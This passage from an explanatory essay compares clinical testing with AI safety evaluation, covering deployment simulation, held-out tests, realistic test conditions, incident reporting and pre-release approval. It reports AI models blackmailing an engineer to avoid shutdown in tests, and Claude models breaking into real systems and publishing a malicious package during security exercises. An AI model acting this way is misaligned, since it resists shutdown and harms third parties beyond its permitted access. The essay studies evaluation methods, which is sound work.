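The technique requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial chatbots. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RARETRAP, which requires only sending questions and reading answers. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where researchers tried both, but nobody has validated it for much rarer behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities as low as one in a billion and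 proposes a better way to score such estimates.

### Replaying real conversations

Clinical testers reweight results to match how common a disease is in practice. OpenAI's closest equivalent is deployment simulation, which takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will give them after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing any data from real use.

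*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the GPT-5.4 forecasts from deployment simulation got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. For these behaviours, deployment simulation also estimated the new rate more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of 11 comparisons. This second advantage is less certain, because if the two methods were equally good, deployment simulation would still win at least 8 of 11 by chance about 11% of the time.

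This method measures common failures better than rare ones. If one conversation in a million involves a particular rare disease, 1.3 million conversations would include about one. Developers would still need to collect extra cases of that disease and use the logs only to estimate how often it comes up. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead, but these may not represent the developer's users. Agents are the hardest to replay because their behaviour depends on files and online services that may have changed.

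### Held-out cases and realistic conditions

#### Training on cases like the test

Testers usually hold some cases out of training to check whether a system has learned more than the examples it saw. This works poorly if the held-out cases closely resemble the training cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that tempt an AI to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained a Claude model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of bad behaviour on these tests fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the training examples also gave good ethical reasons. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits.

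When the researchers instead trained the model on quite different data, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, it improved as much on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better in a broader assessment.

Developers of clinical chatbots should hold whole kinds of cases out of training and use them for testing. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of invented cases of heart attack without chest pain. Testing it on new cases written from the same template would show whether it had learned the template. A better test would use real records from another hospital, and other diseases with a missing typical symptom, such as appendicitis without fever. If the chatbot improves only on the first test, the developer has made the weakness harder to detect without removing it.

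#### When the simulation was real

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

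Anthropic later recreated that situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These figures do not estimate risk in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic cannot adjust for that without knowing how often such situations arise outside tests. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning also correctly treated at least part of the setting as fake, so the results do not show what the model would do if it recognised that the setting was real.

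Test conditions should therefore match real use in the task, in what the system can access, and in how real the situation appears. A clinical agent should be tested in real record software, with its usual delays, missing results and permissions, but with no way to affect a patient. Testers should check that isolation themselves instead of relying on the instructions they gave the model. Replayed conversations help with realism because models show signs of suspecting a test about as often during them as in real use. They help much less with agents, for which test conditions matter most.

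### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Works for general AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Case counts and intervals for each category | Yes | Any tester can publish them. They reveal that the 64 emergency answers in Ramaswamy and colleagues came from four descriptions. |
| Matched pairs | Yes | Changing one detail is cheap and exposed the fault in the crisis helpline. |
| Reweighting to real frequency | Partly | Developers can replay their logs, but outsiders usually can't, and agents are hard to replay. |
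| Stated exclusions | Only if software enforces them | People ask about emergencies whatever the disclaimer says, and chatbots are confident when wrong. |
| Minimum performance floors | For defined tasks | Triage can have a floor, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues got miss rates from 17% to 50% by changing the format. |
| Disclosure of untested groups | Yes, with a change | Nobody can list everything untested, so developers should list what they tested and treat the rest as unknown. |
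| Staged release | Partly | Use grows quickly enough to reveal rare errors, but only if someone can recognise them. |
| Incident reporting | Yes for agents, partly for chatbots | Agents leave records of their actions, while harm from bad advice usually happens out of sight. |

A single hospital could take 12 years to detect the rarely reported error described earlier, but a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would reach the same number of uses in under 15 hours. The early stages of a chatbot's release can therefore be much larger than the first 500 patients in the Utah prescribing pilot and still be short. But the developer would learn little about missed diagnoses from these stages unless it followed up some users, with their consent, to find out what illness they turned out to have.

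Anthropic's search for incidents shows both the value and the limits of records. Its first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. The company found a fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It published the results voluntarily and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. When reporting is voluntary, the companies that search least carefully will disclose the least about their incidents.

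### The dispute over approval before release

Some critics want general AI to pass a safety review before release, as drugs and high-risk medical devices do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a review like the FDA's to the US Senate in May 2023. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, developed a similar idea that would require developers to prove their systems are safe. Ramaswamy and colleagues limit their proposal to consumer health AI, which they say may need a review like the one for medical devices. At a minimum, they want outside evidence, before widespread release, that it handles emergencies safely.

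The main argument against approving a whole general system is that its safety depends on how people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful or harmless. A reviewer who tests the model alone lacks it too. Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument, since the company says that building tests that represent an AI system's behaviour in real use is still an unsolved problem. It does not conclude that developers should give up testing, and it supports slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up.

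Another objection is that medicine often fails to follow its own rules. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who were criticising medical AI, not proposals for general AI, found that almost no authorised devices had trials measuring patient outcomes, and most studies of commercial radiology AI don't report results by subgroup. A similar system for chatbots could give them an official endorsement with little evidence. But this is mainly an argument for enforcing the rules and publishing the results, because the methods can work when people use them.

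The narrower proposal is the most convincing, because a company that advertises triage advice has stated what its product is for, while a general chatbot has no stated use. A regulator could require a minimum sensitivity for emergencies, including less obvious ones, and publish the number of cases. The regulator would have to fix the answer format in advance and test the product as patients use it, with follow-up questions. The format can change the result, since the six models in the replication would pass a 25% limit on missed emergencies with one-letter answers but fail it with free replies.

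A company could avoid such a rule by removing the word "health" from its advertising while people kept asking the same questions. Regulators could prevent this by extending the rule to any chatbot that many people use for medical advice, whatever its stated purpose. They would need usage figures from developers to identify those chatbots.
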